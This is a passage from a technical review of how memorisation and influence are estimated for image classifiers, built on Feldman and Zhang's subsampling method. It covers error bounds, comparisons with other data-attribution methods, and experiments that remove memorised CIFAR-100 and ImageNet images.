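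Feldman and Zhang trained each model on 70% of the training set. Training on 50% would give the most precise estimates for a given number of runs, but 70% needs only about a fifth more runs to match that precision, and the models are closer to the ones the theory is about. ResNet-50 networks trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 had an average test accuracy of 72.3%, against about 76% with the full training set. Feldman and Zhang describe 70% only as a rough balance, and they used it for all three benchmarks without tuning it to each.

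The share of training images in each subset also affects which relationships show up. Suppose two training bees are so similar that either one is enough for a correct answer on a test bee. Removing one then matters only if the other is missing too, which happens in about 30% of subsets at a share of 70% and 90% of subsets at a share of 10%. On CIFAR-10, for example, Ilyas and colleagues detected a group of near-duplicates of a test image with 10% subsets but not with 50% subsets. They expect larger subsets to work better when a prediction depends on only a few training images, and a simulation with linear regression supported this. Since the long tail theory is mainly about singletons, this is another reason to prefer 70% to 50%.

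### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide the credit for a joint result among the participants. Here the participants are training images, and the result is the probability of a correct prediction on *z*. To find an image's Shapley value, one calculates its average contribution to random sets of other images, separately for each size of set, and then averages over all the sizes. The average contribution to a set of *m* − 1 others is exactly the subsampled influence, so

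$$\text{Shapley value of image } i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\operatorname{infl}_m(A,S,i,z).$$

Feldman and Zhang justify their measure partly by saying that it is closely related to the Shapley value when *m* = *n*/2, because a subset chosen at random from all possible subsets usually contains about half of the images. But *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) defines the average over all subsets as the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, from the empty set to the full training set, so an image that helps only when there are few others could have a much higher Shapley value than its influence at 0.7*n*. This weakens one argument for the measure but does not affect the estimates, which do not use the Shapley value.

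Wang and Jia give a better argument for averaging over subsets. They repeatedly ranked 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, by their contribution to a network's overall accuracy, changing only the random seeds used in training. Leave-one-out rankings from different runs were almost uncorrelated (an average rank correlation of about 0.001), and Shapley rankings were little better (0.038). Banzhaf rankings were fairly stable (0.856). Wang and Jia also prove that reusing each trained model for every image, as Feldman and Zhang do, reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of *n* compared with sampling separately for each image. Their experiment measured contributions to overall accuracy, not to predictions on single test images.

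### The same method with other models

Models trained with and without an example can also be compared for language models, using the loss (a penalty for poor predictions) instead of the number of correct labels. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of a set of 1,500 questions with answers. For 100 of the questions, the set contained five nearly identical versions of the answer. The self-influence of these records averaged 0.495, against 1.410 for unique records, yet the models reproduced their answers much more closely than those in unique records. As with the duplicated bee, the influence was split among the versions.

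Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern among photographs when they trained 1,000 networks on subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. One image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate in the training data had an influence of 0.6681 on it. They could see this from the influence values for all the training images, but not from the memorisation score alone.

Feldman and Zhang published their memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so most researchers who need the CIFAR-100 scores do not have to train thousands of models. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) still uses the published CIFAR-100 scores as the reference for testing a measure that takes less computation. Others run the method on a smaller scale. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models for their digit-sum experiments, each on 80% of the data, and found that examples containing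 the rare digit 9 had high scores on average. Each example was left out of the training data for only about 20 models, so the individual scores are much less precise than Feldman and Zhang's.

### How large are the errors?

Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the error of their estimates. If $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the estimated influence of image *i* on *z* from *t* training runs, and *p* is the smaller of *m*/*n* and 1 − *m*/*n*, then

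$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{\mu}_i-\operatorname{infl}_m(A,S,i,z)\right)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{1}{p(1-p)\,t}+\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(-\tfrac{pt}{16}\right).$$

With 70% subsets, *p* is 0.3. The first term reflects the sizes of the two groups of models, with and without the image. The second accounts for the chance that one group is unusually small, and is negligible here. The number of training images enters only through *p*, so a dataset with a million images needs no more runs than one with 50,000 for the same precision on each pair.

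For 4,000 runs the right-hand side is 0.0012, so the typical error (its square root) is at most 0.035. For 2,000 runs the typical error is at most 0.049.

These limits are about twice as large as they need to be. The proof uses only half of the models for each probability, and it allows for groups with half the expected number of models. A direct calculation is simple, because each group's count of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The variance of a single prediction is at most 1/4, so for ImageNet, with about 1,400 models that include an image and 600 that don't, the standard error of an influence is at most

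$$\sqrt{\frac{1/4}{1400}+\frac{1/4}{600}}\approx 0.024.$$

This includes the randomness in training as well as in the choice of subsets.

| | MNIST and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Limit on the typical error, from the proof | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Largest standard error, from the binomial variance | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Distance of an influence of 0.15 from zero, in standard errors | at least 8.7 | at least 6.1 |

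Feldman and Zhang would have needed about 42 million training runs, instead of 4,000, to reach a standard error of 0.017 on CIFAR-100 by leaving out one image at a time.

A threshold of six standard errors would be excessive for a single comparison, but ImageNet has about 64 million pairs of a training image and a validation image from the same class. Suppose that none of these pairs had any influence and that the errors followed a bell curve with the largest possible standard error. A threshold of two standard errors, a common standard in science, would select about 1.5 million pairs. A threshold of 0.10 would select about 1,300. At 0.15 the expected number falls to about 0.02, so even one pair would be very unlikely to pass the threshold by chance. The calculation does not require the pairs to be independent, which matters because all the estimates come from the same 2,000 models.

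### Selecting high-influence pairs

Feldman and Zhang call a training image and a test image a high-influence pair if they meet three conditions:

- The training image has an estimated memorisation score of at least 0.25.
- Its estimated influence on the test image is at least 0.15.
- Both images have the same label.

The training and test images must have the same label because the theory only explains why an image should help with others from its own subpopulation. This condition also reduces the number of candidate pairs, and therefore the number of chance findings. CIFAR-100 has 500 million possible pairs, but only 5 million of them have matching labels.

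The threshold of 0.25 is a judgement about what counts as substantial memorisation. Feldman and Zhang consider its exact value less important, partly because each training image has only one memorisation score, which leaves far fewer estimates that could exceed the threshold by chance.

They chose the threshold of 0.15 more carefully because of selection bias. With a standard error of 0.024 after 2,000 runs, a pair whose true subsampled influence is 0.13 has about a one-in-five chance of reaching the threshold. A pair with a true value of 0.17 has the same chance of missing it. Because weak influences are much more common than strong ones, more pairs are wrongly included than wrongly excluded, and the estimates for pairs just above the threshold tend to be too high.

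To see how much this mattered, Feldman and Zhang ran the procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 new models each time, and tried various thresholds. At 0.15, one run selected 1,095 pairs and the other 1,062, and about 82% of each set's pairs were also in the other. Their target was a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7, meaning that pairs found in both sets make up at least 70% of all distinct pairs across the two. Agreement was clearly worse at thresholds around 0.1, though even there the two runs' estimates differed by less than 0.015 on average. They found almost no selection bias in the memorisation scores.

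Most of the roughly 18% of pairs that appeared in only one set probably have a real influence close to the threshold, because a pair with no influence would almost never reach 0.15 in either run. The list is therefore reliable evidence that influence exists, but a less reliable count of the pairs above exactly 0.15. The final CIFAR-100 list should be somewhat more stable than either of these two sets because it uses 4,000 models.

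Feldman and Zhang did this check only on CIFAR-100, then applied the same thresholds to MNIST and ImageNet for consistency. The ImageNet estimates also come from 2,000 models, so their standard errors should be similar to those in the two test runs. The overlap between repeated ImageNet lists could still differ from 82%, because it depends on how many pairs have a true influence near 0.15.

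## How far can the memorisation and influence scores be trusted?

When Feldman and Zhang repeated their procedure on CIFAR-100 with new models, they got nearly the same scores. This suggests that chance has little effect on the estimates, but not that they match the scores Feldman defined. His definition compares training on all 50,000 images with training on all but one, whereas the estimates come from networks that each trained on 70% of the images. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper objected that they had never compared the estimates with the exact scores, and that calling the subsampled influence "closely-related" to the exact one explained nothing. The reviewer wanted direct leave-one-out estimates on a small dataset, but admitted that these would be hard to compute.

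The published paper has no such comparison, although Feldman and Zhang describe their estimates as "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences". Their error bound does not support this, because it limits only the distance between an estimate and the subsampled influence. That distance shrinks towards zero as they train more models, but the distance between the subsampled and the exact influence stays the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes separating the target from the approximation used to estimate it as a major lesson of recent work in this field.

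A small version of the missing experiment would now be practical. A laboratory could train 1,000 networks on a full training set and, for each of 20 chosen images, another 1,000 with that image left out. These 21,000 runs would estimate each influence with a standard error of at most 0.022. At the speed Ilyas and colleagues reached in 2022, the runs would take about a day for small networks on CIFAR-10.

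### Two images that cover for each other

The two quantities can differ a lot when a training image has a close substitute. Suppose CIFAR-100 contains two photographs of the half-hidden bee. A network that trains on either one labels both correctly, and a network that trains on neither always gets both wrong. If one photograph is removed from the full training set, the network still labels both correctly, so each has an exact memorisation score of 0.

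With 70% subsets, networks that trained on the first photograph always label it correctly. Networks that did not train on it still label it correctly if they trained on the second, which happens 70% of the time. The subsampled score is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, above the 0.25 threshold. If the same two photographs determine whether a network labels a test bee correctly, each also has a subsampled influence of 0.3 on it. The test bee would then appear in two high-influence pairs, although both exact influences are 0.

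For a group of *k* interchangeable images, the subsampled score is the probability that all the others are missing, which is about 0.3 to the power *k* − 1:

| Interchangeable training images | Exact score | Subsampled score, 70% subsets | Subsampled score, 50% subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

With 70% subsets, only pairs of images can pass the thresholds this way, and only barely. If networks that had seen neither bee still guessed correctly 28% of the time, the score would fall to 0.72 × 0.3, or about 0.22, and neither image would count as memorised. A score well above 0.3 cannot come from a pair of perfect substitutes.

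Subsampling can also underestimate influence. If two training images help with a test image only when both are present, each has an exact influence of 1 but a subsampled influence of 0.7, because the other image is missing from 30% of the subsets.

Feldman's lemma gives a rough limit on how common large errors can be. It implies that the average subsampled score equals the generalisation gap of networks trained on 70% of the data. On CIFAR-100 that gap is about 0.277 (100% − 72.3%), compared with 0.239 for networks trained on the full set, so the subsampled scores are about 0.038 too high on average. Unless many images have scores that are too low, at most 15% of the training images (0.038/0.25), or about 7,500, can have a subsampled score at least 0.25 above the exact one. Since 18,099 images passed the threshold of 0.25, more than 10,000 of them should have an exact score above zero.

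For claims about networks trained on 35,000 images, there is no gap, because the subsampled score is an average of exact scores at that size. The long tail theory applies to training sets of that size as much as to larger ones. The reviewer's objection is stronger against claims about the full benchmark, such as the claim that removing one particular CIFAR-100 image would change a particular prediction.

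Exact leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that removing an example takes away only the information unique to it, because similar examples retain what they share with it. Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested leaving out a whole subpopulation at once, which would give the two bees a joint score of 1. The reviewer added that one could still call this memorisation, but then it would not be limited to the long tail.

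### Memorisation or difficulty?

Becker and colleagues raised a different objection in 2026. They compare the memorisation score to a test on a validation set of one image, because the score mostly reflects how often networks get an image wrong when they haven't trained on it. In their view, the score directly measures how well networks generalise from the other images to this one, or how unusual the image is, instead of memorisation.

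Their own measure gives each training image a random label and records how often an extra output layer can learn that label from the network's features. They averaged it over 50 training runs on CIFAR-100 and compared it with Feldman and Zhang's published scores. The correlation was only 0.08, so each measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Noise in the new measure cannot explain this, since repeated estimates of it had a correlation of about 0.9. The distributions also differ, with Feldman and Zhang's scores clustering at the two ends of the scale and the random-label scores roughly following a bell curve.

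Becker and colleagues are right about the arithmetic, but Feldman needed to capture how well the other images predict a label, because his argument applies only to labels they do not predict. A random label is unpredictable for any image, typical or not, so the random-label measure shows how easily a network can attach an arbitrary label to an image. Feldman's score shows how much the network needed that image to learn its actual label. A plain close-up of a bee could score high on the random-label measure and near zero on Feldman's, so a low correlation between them is not very surprising.

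The objection does limit what one can infer from a score. A network may have retained something specific about an image even when the image's score is low. A high score also does not show why an image was hard to predict, since Feldman and Zhang's examples with scores near 1 include atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. Becker and colleagues also treat the low correlation as support for their view that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly coupled. This support is weak, because two measures of different things can be uncorrelated whatever effect memorisation has on accuracy.

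### Agreement between architectures

Scores that depended heavily on the choice of network would be poor measures of the images themselves. Feldman and Zhang tested for this by estimating the scores again on CIFAR-100 with three other architectures (ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet-100), using 2,000 training runs for each. They compared the results with those from ResNet-50, and used the two repeated ResNet-50 runs to show how much disagreement chance alone would produce.

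The memorised images and high-influence pairs were largely the same across architectures. The remaining differences seemed to follow test accuracy, which makes sense because a less accurate network that still fits its training set will have higher memorisation scores on average. Feldman and Zhang suggest that architecture may matter little as long as accuracy is similar.

Researchers could therefore use a smaller network in place of a larger one. A pass through the CIFAR-100 training data took 17 seconds with ResNet-18 and 90 seconds with ResNet-50, so the same number of runs would take about a fifth of the time.

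The check covers only four convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Feldman and Zhang did not repeat it on ImageNet or with vision transformers. It also does not answer the first reviewer, who noted that it compares training methods rather than ways of estimating influence. They trained every architecture on 70% subsets, so the two interchangeable bees could score 0.3 with all of them.

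### Why retraining only the last layer failed

Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method. They trained one ResNet-50 on the whole CIFAR-100 training set and used the output of its second-to-last layer as a fixed representation of each image. For each of 4,000 random subsets, they then trained only a new final layer, a linear classifier that predicts one of the 100 classes from the representation. This was 720 times faster than training the whole network.

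The idea was reasonable. The final layer has more than 200,000 weights, about four for each training image, so it might have done much of the memorising itself. The results were very different from those of full retraining:

| | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Average test accuracy with 70% subsets | 75.8% | 72.3% |
| Training images with a memorisation score above 0.25 | 38 | 18,099 |

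The method failed because the network that produced the representation had already trained on every image, including those withheld from the final layer. It had learned to represent the half-hidden bee much like other bees, so a new final layer could label it correctly without training on it. The accuracies support this explanation. The original network scored 75.9% on the test set. Withholding 30% of the images from the final layer barely lowered that score, whereas withholding them from the whole network lowered it by more than three points.

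The faster method produced 457 pairs with an influence of at least 0.15, but Feldman and Zhang saw no visual similarity between the images in most of them. Any shortcut that reuses features from a network trained on the full data could have the same problem.

Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the representation, before the final layer. The experiment does not show how far before the final layer it happens. One NeurIPS reviewer suggested repeating it with the last two layers, then the last three, and so on.

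Becker and colleagues later applied their random-label measure to individual layers. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, almost none of the random labels could be recovered after the first of 12 blocks of layers, but many could be after the later blocks. An output layer attached to an untrained network could not learn the labels. These results also suggest that memorisation depends on features that the network develops during training. But given the correlation of 0.08 on CIFAR-100, they do not directly confirm Feldman and Zhang's result.

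### Cheaper estimates and how they compare with retraining

Training thousands of networks is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Two of the simplest give each training image a single score and do not identify the test images it affects:

- The consistency score of Jiang and colleagues uses only the networks trained without the image. Computing it directly still requires many training runs, so they also studied cheaper proxies.
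- The forgetting score of Toneva and colleagues records whether a network classifies an image correctly at some point in training and later gets it wrong. It needs no retraining. Toneva and colleagues found that images that are never forgotten tend to contribute little to accuracy, but Feldman and Zhang say that forgetting is not directly related to their notion of memorisation.

Influence functions do estimate the effect of a training example on a particular test example, and they need only one trained network. The method, which comes from statistics, asks how the network's weights would shift if a training example counted slightly less, and how that shift would change the loss on the test example. For a training example *z* and a test example *z*′, the estimate is proportional to

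$$\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, which describes how the loss on an example changes when the weights change slightly. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss. A positive value means that removing the training example should raise the loss on the test example.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, and that the standard repairs move the estimate away from leave-one-out. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, partly defend influence functions by proving that, under certain conditions, they approximate the effect of a small change in an example's weight, followed through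 a long training run. This result does not require the loss to have a single minimum.

*LoRIF* (2026) includes an unusually direct test of such methods, though on text. The experimenters trained GPT2-small, a small language model, on 1,024 text sequences, then retrained it leaving out each of 50 randomly chosen sequences in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in total, and averaged the effect of each removal over the seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls this average the expected leave-one-out score, and Feldman's definition also averages over the randomness in training. For each test passage, the experimenters ranked the 50 sequences by their measured effect and compared this with the ranking that influence estimates predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for an older method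 called LoGRA. The estimates contain information about single examples, but they get much of the ranking wrong.

Other researchers have tested whether the top-ranked examples for language models are at least relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues removed all training sentences with a particular grammatical construction or fact, then retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the construction or fact from those sentences. Influence functions mostly ranked relevant sentences highly, but these did not always contain the construction or fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant training data makes attribution less accurate. One reason may be that redundant examples can have no effect individually, as with the two bees.

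#### Methods with a closer match to retraining

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, are closer to Feldman and Zhang's approach but require more computation. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from the list of images it was trained on. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99.

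The formula predicts the margin between the scores for the correct class and the strongest wrong class, so it also reflects changes in confidence, while Feldman and Zhang's influence score reflects only changes in how often the answer is right. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make the prediction wrong. Many predictions therefore depend on a small group of images, and measuring the influence of one image at a time can miss this.

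Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report the best recent results on images in *MAGIC*. They fix all the randomness in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, then work backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a small change in each training image's weight would affect the loss on a test image. To test the method, they removed random sets of 500 images (1%) from CIFAR-10 and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. The method works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which may require altering a standard training procedure.

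Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with ten random seeds. The correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. They also tried to save computation by running backward passes from combinations of test images instead of single ones. With 1% of the images removed, their best method had a correlation of 0.34 using a tenth as many backward passes as test images, and 0.45 using a fifth as many.

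| Method | Main assumption | Agreement with retraining | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampled influence (2020) | Networks trained on 70% of the data resemble those trained on all of it | No comparison with exact leave-one-out | 4,000 training runs for all CIFAR-100 pairs |
| Datamodels (2022) | The effects of training images add up | Above 0.99 on new random subsets | 300,000 training runs for all CIFAR-10 pairs |
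| Approximate influence functions | Training ends at a well-behaved minimum | About 0.25 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed; 0.36 to 0.40 for single text sequences | Roughly fixed, however many test images there are |
| MAGIC (2025) | Training responds smoothly to small changes | 0.91 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed | Equivalent to 3–5 training runs per test image |

For a handful of test images, MAGIC takes far less compute than training 4,000 networks. For all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100, it would take the equivalent of 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, and the results would apply to only one setting of the random seeds. Feldman and Zhang's method therefore takes less compute for a search through every pair of training and test images.

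The high correlations also come from removing hundreds of images at once. According to *Bergson* (2026), a guide to data attribution software, these methods assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each member. This assumption fails for the two bees, because removing either one alone has no effect but removing both changes the prediction. Removing a random 1% of the images would take out both bees in only about one in 10,000 trials, so the test would hardly ever reveal the error. Removing 5% would take out both in about one in 400. None of these tests removes single images from an image benchmark, so none provides the comparison that the NeurIPS reviewer asked for in 2020.

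## How much do memorised images improve test accuracy?

The clearest evidence comes from a 2020 retraining experiment on CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang removed up to 1,015 memorised training images, each of which measurably affected the prediction for at least one test image. Test accuracy fell by 2.54 percentage points, and nearly all of the loss was on those test images. They also removed memorised images from ImageNet, whether or not the images helped test predictions, and that result is harder to interpret.

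### What high-scoring images look like

Feldman and Zhang display training images with memorisation scores near 0, 0.5 and 1. Some of the images near 0 are clearly typical of their class, while those near 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) saw a similar pattern when they ranked ImageNet images by self-influence, which they estimated with influence functions instead of retraining. The top tenth contained mislabelled images and scenes with several things in them besides the labelled object. In the bottom tenth, the labelled object usually filled most of the image.

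Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, point out that Feldman and Zhang judged how typical an image was only by eye. Zheng and Jiang could measure typicality for text because one collection of film reviews has a label for every phrase as well as every sentence. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative sentences were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorised tenth of those sentences and 15% in the least memorised tenth. Memorised sentences were therefore measurably unusual, but no one has similar annotations for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

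A high memorisation score does not show whether an image is rare, mislabelled or intrinsically difficult. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, argue that scores based on leaving examples out are similar for all three. They propose training a network on half of the data, continuing on the other half, and recording when it forgets each example from the first half. In their experiments, networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and difficult ones not at all. When they gave 10% of CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, forgetting time scored 0.94 at identifying those images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measures from the first round of training scored between 0.58 and 0.90.

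### Removing memorised images from ImageNet

About 32% of ImageNet's training images, or 410,000, have memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Feldman and Zhang removed them, trained new networks on the rest, and found that accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of random images lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. The difference of 0.8 points corresponds to 400 of the 50,000 validation images.

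Zheng and Jiang found an effect in the same direction on a sample of CIFAR-10 and on three text tasks. On the film reviews, removing the most memorised 30% of sentences lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing random sentences lowered it by 0.70.

These results make it unlikely that high-scoring images are mostly junk, because removing junk should lower test accuracy less than removing random images. It is much less clear how much of the high-scoring images' value comes from memorising their labels.

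Feldman and Zhang suggest that removing random images lowers accuracy less than removing high-scoring ones because most random images are easy and contribute nothing, but that cannot be the whole explanation. A random 32% of ImageNet includes about 32% of the high-scoring images. If only those images affected accuracy and their effects added up, random removal would have lowered it by about 1.1 points instead of 2.6. The other 279,000 or so images in the random sample probably contributed something, at least collectively.

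Removing every image above a score threshold also changes the mix of data in a way that random removal does not. It can eliminate whole kinds of image, and it takes more images from difficult classes than from easy ones. Random removal leaves fewer images of every kind but rarely eliminates a common kind. Removing any distinctive group of images might therefore reduce test accuracy more than random removal does, whether or not networks had memorised them.

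#### Removing easy images instead

Published results disagree about how removing low-scoring images affects accuracy. Schioppa and colleagues ranked ImageNet images by self-influence, then retrained a ResNet-50 after removing increasing shares from either end of the ranking. Removing the least self-influential images hurt accuracy more than removing the most self-influential ones. They concluded that typical images, which give a network a solid basis for classification, were more useful in this setting than images it had to memorise.

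*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) uses several scores, including Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, to decide which ImageNet images to discard. Networks trained on only the 80% of images with the highest memorisation scores had about the same top-5 accuracy as networks trained on all the images. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

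Two differences might explain the conflict. *Beyond neural scaling laws* found that every ranking it tested made class sizes more uneven, which lowered accuracy, so it kept the classes partly balanced. Schioppa and colleagues describe no such correction. The rankings also differ, because influence functions only approximate the effect of retraining. Repeating both experiments with the same ranking and the same balancing would show which difference matters.

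The gain in accuracy may also depend on the amount of training data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* finds, in a simple linear model and in experiments on CIFAR-10, that when pruning a training set it is better to keep easy examples if data are scarce and hard ones if data are plentiful. A network with few images still has to learn what a typical member of each class looks like.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) corrects part of that theory by showing that keeping only the hardest examples is not quite optimal, even with far more examples than dimensions. Doing so gives an error about 16% higher than the best rule, which keeps a slightly different band of examples near the boundary between classes. "Hard" in these models means close to that boundary, not from a rare subpopulation, so the theory has little bearing on Feldman's explanation.

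#### The effect of wrong labels

Some of the 410,000 ImageNet images that Feldman and Zhang removed were mislabelled. Removing mislabelled images should raise accuracy, so the overall change in accuracy would understate how much the correctly labelled images help.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) gives an idea of how much of the benefit of memorisation wrong labels could hide. Its method measures how strongly a network favours each image's given label over the other labels, averaged over training, and discards the images with the lowest values. On CIFAR-100, discarding 13% of the training images reduced test error from 33.0% to 31.8%, whereas discarding images at random always increased it. On ImageNet, the method flagged fewer than 3% of the images, and discarding them barely changed the error (24.2% before and 24.4% after). Wrong labels may therefore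 hide much of the benefit on CIFAR-100 but probably little on ImageNet.

Removing high-scoring examples clearly improves a model when the training data is noisy enough. Schioppa and colleagues trained a translation model on 100 million sentence pairs from the web, many of which were not translations. The model scored 17.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, when trained on all the pairs, and 30.8 when trained on only the 10% that were least self-influential. The score fell to 19.6 with only the bottom 1%, possibly because those sentences were too simple to teach the model much.

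*Captured by Captions* (2025) found that removing memorised photographs from the training data can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on how many are removed. It studies CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The researchers removed the most memorised photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, then retrained the model and tested its features on ImageNet. Removing up to 100 photographs raised accuracy sharply, but somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, accuracy fell below the level after random removal. The researchers attribute the early gain to removing photographs with wrong captions, and the later loss to removing atypical but useful ones. In a separate test, photographs with deliberately shuffled captions had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the others. ImageNet classifiers in Feldman and Zhang's experiment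 showed no comparable gain from removing memorised images, which fits with ImageNet's cleaner labels.

#### New outliers replace the old ones

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that removing memorised images from the training set lowered accuracy by at most two points, and that networks trained without them still memorised other images. To choose which images to remove, they used an attack to infer whether a given image was in the training set. They removed the 5,000 images most exposed to this attack from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These images matched the outliers that Feldman and Zhang had identified.

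On CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack originally detected 1.5% of the training images. It detected only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed images, but this rose to 0.6% after Carlini and colleagues removed the other 5,000 and retrained. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Their experiments suggest that ordinary images become outliers when more extreme ones are removed. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) reports that accuracy fell when three such layers of outliers were removed.

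The ImageNet experiment therefore compares networks that memorise different images. It does not compare memorising with not memorising.

### High-influence pairs

Feldman and Zhang avoided many of these problems by searching for high-influence pairs. In each pair, training on a memorised image raises the model's chance of correctly classifying a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

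| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Distinct test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test images | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 (94%) | 774 (87%) | 1,298 (89%) |

The number for MNIST is low, as the long tail theory would predict. Handwritten digits vary little, and each class has about 6,000 training images, so few predictions on test digits depend on any single training image.

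Selection bias probably inflates the counts for the other two benchmarks slightly. On CIFAR-100, the two trial runs with 2,000 models produced 5% and 8% more pairs than the final 4,000 models did. The ImageNet list also comes from 2,000 models, so it may be a few per cent too long.

Most of the influences are moderate. More than 80% are below 0.4, and those above 0.4 nearly always involve near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

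According to the theory, the memorised images that matter most are singletons, so a test image that benefits should usually depend on just one training image. The last row of the table is consistent with this, but the method is biased towards this result. It misses groups of three or more interchangeable training images because their individual influences are too small. It also counts a test image as depending on one training image even if a second has an influence of 0.14. The figures of 87% and 89% therefore apply only to the pairs that the method can detect, and many other test images may depend on small groups.

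A NeurIPS reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper asked for the correlation between memorisation and influence. The published version does not include it, so it is unclear whether a training image with a memorisation score of 0.9 tends to improve test predictions more than one with a score of 0.3.

### Retraining without the helpful images

To measure how much the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs improve test accuracy, Feldman and Zhang removed them all and retrained ResNet-50 networks on the rest. They compared the accuracy of these networks with that of networks trained on the full set, averaging over 100 runs.

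| Test images | Accuracy with the full training set | Accuracy without the helpful images | Loss | Contribution to the overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 888 in high-influence pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% | 26.76 points | 2.38 points |
| The other 9,112 | 76.44% | 76.26% | 0.18 points | 0.16 points |
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% | 2.54 points | 2.54 points |

The second row follows from the other two. The 888 images make up 8.88% of the test set, so a loss of 26.76 points on them lowers overall accuracy by 0.0888 × 26.76, or 2.38 points. That leaves 0.16 points for the rest of the test set, which Feldman and Zhang note is less than one standard deviation. With 100 runs, this could still be a real but very small effect.

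Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images hardly changed, which suggests that the networks had learned little of general use from the removed images. This is close to Feldman's model, which assumes that memorising a label improves predictions on only one subpopulation.

The loss is also large for so few images. The pairs contain at most 1,015 distinct training images, about 2% of the total. When Feldman and Zhang left out a random 30% of CIFAR-100's training images, or 15,000, accuracy fell by about 3.8 points. Removing the helpful images therefore lowered accuracy at least ten times as much per image, on average, as removing random ones. Because removing 2% of the data changes the overall mix very little, most of the objections to the ImageNet experiment are much weaker here.

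Feldman and Zhang chose which training images to remove by their effects on this test set, then tested newly trained models on the same test images, so the loss in accuracy might be smaller on a new test set. Suppose each removed image comes from a subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. A new test set of 10,000 images would contain an average of 0.2 images from each such subpopulation, whereas the present one contains at least one. Removing the same training images might then lower accuracy by about 0.5 points instead of 2.54.

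But the new test set would also contain matches for other memorised images that currently have none. The 2.54 points are therefore a better estimate of how much memorised images of this kind collectively add to a CIFAR-100 test score than of how much these particular images add. This reasoning depends on the matches being due to chance, which is doubtful for near-duplicates.

Feldman and Zhang did not repeat the experiment on ImageNet. If accuracy on the 1,462 validation images in ImageNet's pairs also fell by 26.76 points, overall accuracy would fall by 0.78 points. A smaller effect than on CIFAR-100 would not be surprising, because ImageNet's validation set is much smaller relative to its training set.

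### Memorised images with no detected benefit

Of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images with memorisation scores above 0.25, at least 17,084 (94%) do not appear in any high-influence pair. The test set may contain nothing similar to these images, their benefit may be too small to detect, or they may have no benefit.

#### The test set is small

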